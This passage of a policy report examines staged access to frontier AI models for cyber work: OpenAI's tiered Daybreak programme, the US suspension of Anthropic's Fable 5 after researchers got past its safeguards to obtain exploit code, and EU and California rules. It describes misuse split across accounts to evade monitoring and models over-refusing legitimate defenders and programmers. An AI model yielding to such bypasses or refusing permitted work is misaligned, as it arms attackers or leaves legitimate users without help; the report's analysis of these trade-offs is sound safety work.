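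The same launch page shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For a customer who does similar command-line work, a 5-point loss could matter more than the choice between two leading models.

The limits on AI development caused a different problem, because at first Fable 5 applied them without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made the limits visible. Hidden limits interfere with evaluation as well as with work, because someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard held it back.

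### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also gives approved security workers fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access worked in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for a published flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack but wouldn't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, did both.

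In August, OpenAI reorganised these levels into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work such as developing attacks. It checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
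|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These are not false-positive rates either, because not every request is clearly legitimate. One asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which could help a security tester or a thief. The table does show that Blue hardly changes what a defender can do on advanced tasks.

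Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further for security work, so it needed its own capability tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into attacks on one benchmark and worse on another. OpenAI rated it "High" but not "Critical" in cybersecurity, and released it three days after delaying GPT-6 Astra, which had reached "Critical". The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's framework covers how capable a model is but not who may use it. An access decision therefore has to settle who may use the model as well as how capable it is.

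OpenAI said it planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and then widen access through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition as vague as Anthropic's "sufficient" safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI released a public version that refused tasks such as writing attacks.

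Access widened slowly. In late November, according to OpenAI's help page, Blue users still got Astra with the standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber needed separate approval even within Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers. Each stronger model seems to go to a smaller group at first, so a defender can have broad access to the previous model and very little to the newest.

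Anthropic has also moved from choosing partners to accepting applications. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told the company they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

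The dispute was partly about capability, because a bypass matters only if it unlocks something dangerous that people can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the fullest account, reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

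This was the right comparison, for the same reason that the medical and biology trials gave their control groups internet access. It shows that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it is weaker evidence that the technique couldn't have unlocked more on a harder target, where Fable 5 is far ahead of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thought the technique was too narrow to do that, but the company had a lot of money at stake, and the government published no technical case of its own.

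The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that access returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so fixing a bypass that may have posed little danger inconvenienced ordinary programmers. OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

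Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If governments and developers agreed on such a scale before a launch, they could also agree on which scores should lead to a new filter and which to a shutdown. Anthropic also needs a way to suspend access for some users without suspending it for everyone.

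### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. In California, SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build very large models.

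| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing effort | State-of-the-art elicitation, matching what people misusing the model could realistically achieve | The developer publishes its approach and summarises the results, with no minimum effort |
| Safety margin | Required, to allow for missed ability, later improvements and safeguards that fail | Not required |
| Monitoring after release | Required, including free access for outside evaluators | No general duty, but regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risks from internal use |
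| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The Code is much closer to what the evidence in earlier sections supports. A developer that stopped a hacking test at 2.5 million tokens would struggle to argue that it had matched a determined criminal's effort. The Code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first or withholding its weights.

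SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own rules and follow them, so much depends on how they write those rules. Under the framework Anthropic wrote for the law, Mythos 5.1 fell into the lower category of cyber risk, although Anthropic called it the best at hacking of any model it had released. The law is stronger on the first stage of access, because the summaries it requires cover models a company is still using only internally.

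The newest commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in September 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under a White House accord that month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

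### What a small, trusted group can't show

Early partners are a poor guide to how later users will behave. Suppose a developer gives a model to 200 organisations and none of them misuses it. Even if they were a random sample of all users, the true share of misusers could be as high as 1.5% (about 3/n for a sample of n, at 95% confidence), or 1.5 million of 100 million users. But the developer chose these organisations for being trustworthy, so their careful use of the model is hardly any evidence of how the public will use it.

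Misuse is also hard to detect because an attacker can split a job into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days so it could search for patterns after learning of a new trick. Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it finishes a system that stores the records on the customer's own servers. By default, the customer will do any human review. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who sees only one company's records would probably miss an attack spread over several companies.

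Waiting also has drawbacks. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while criminals may be using tools with no such limits. The first people to get access tend to work for large organisations. Stenberg, for example, had to rely on someone else to scan curl with Mythos Preview.

A broad filter can let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Anthropic instead blocked almost all of biology, so programmers and lawyers could use the model in June, though biologists had to wait. That was a reasonable trade for a few months, but a broad filter becomes harder to defend once the developer has the evidence to narrow it.

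Restrictions also lose value as other developers catch up. If models with downloadable weights stay as far behind in cybersecurity as Mantell and Stewart estimated, limiting access to a model like Mythos 5 gives defenders roughly half a year to fix the vulnerabilities it can find before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers and learn from that. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, monitor what people do with them or stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. It should therefore base the decision to publish on what the model can do without safeguards, including after other people have improved it.
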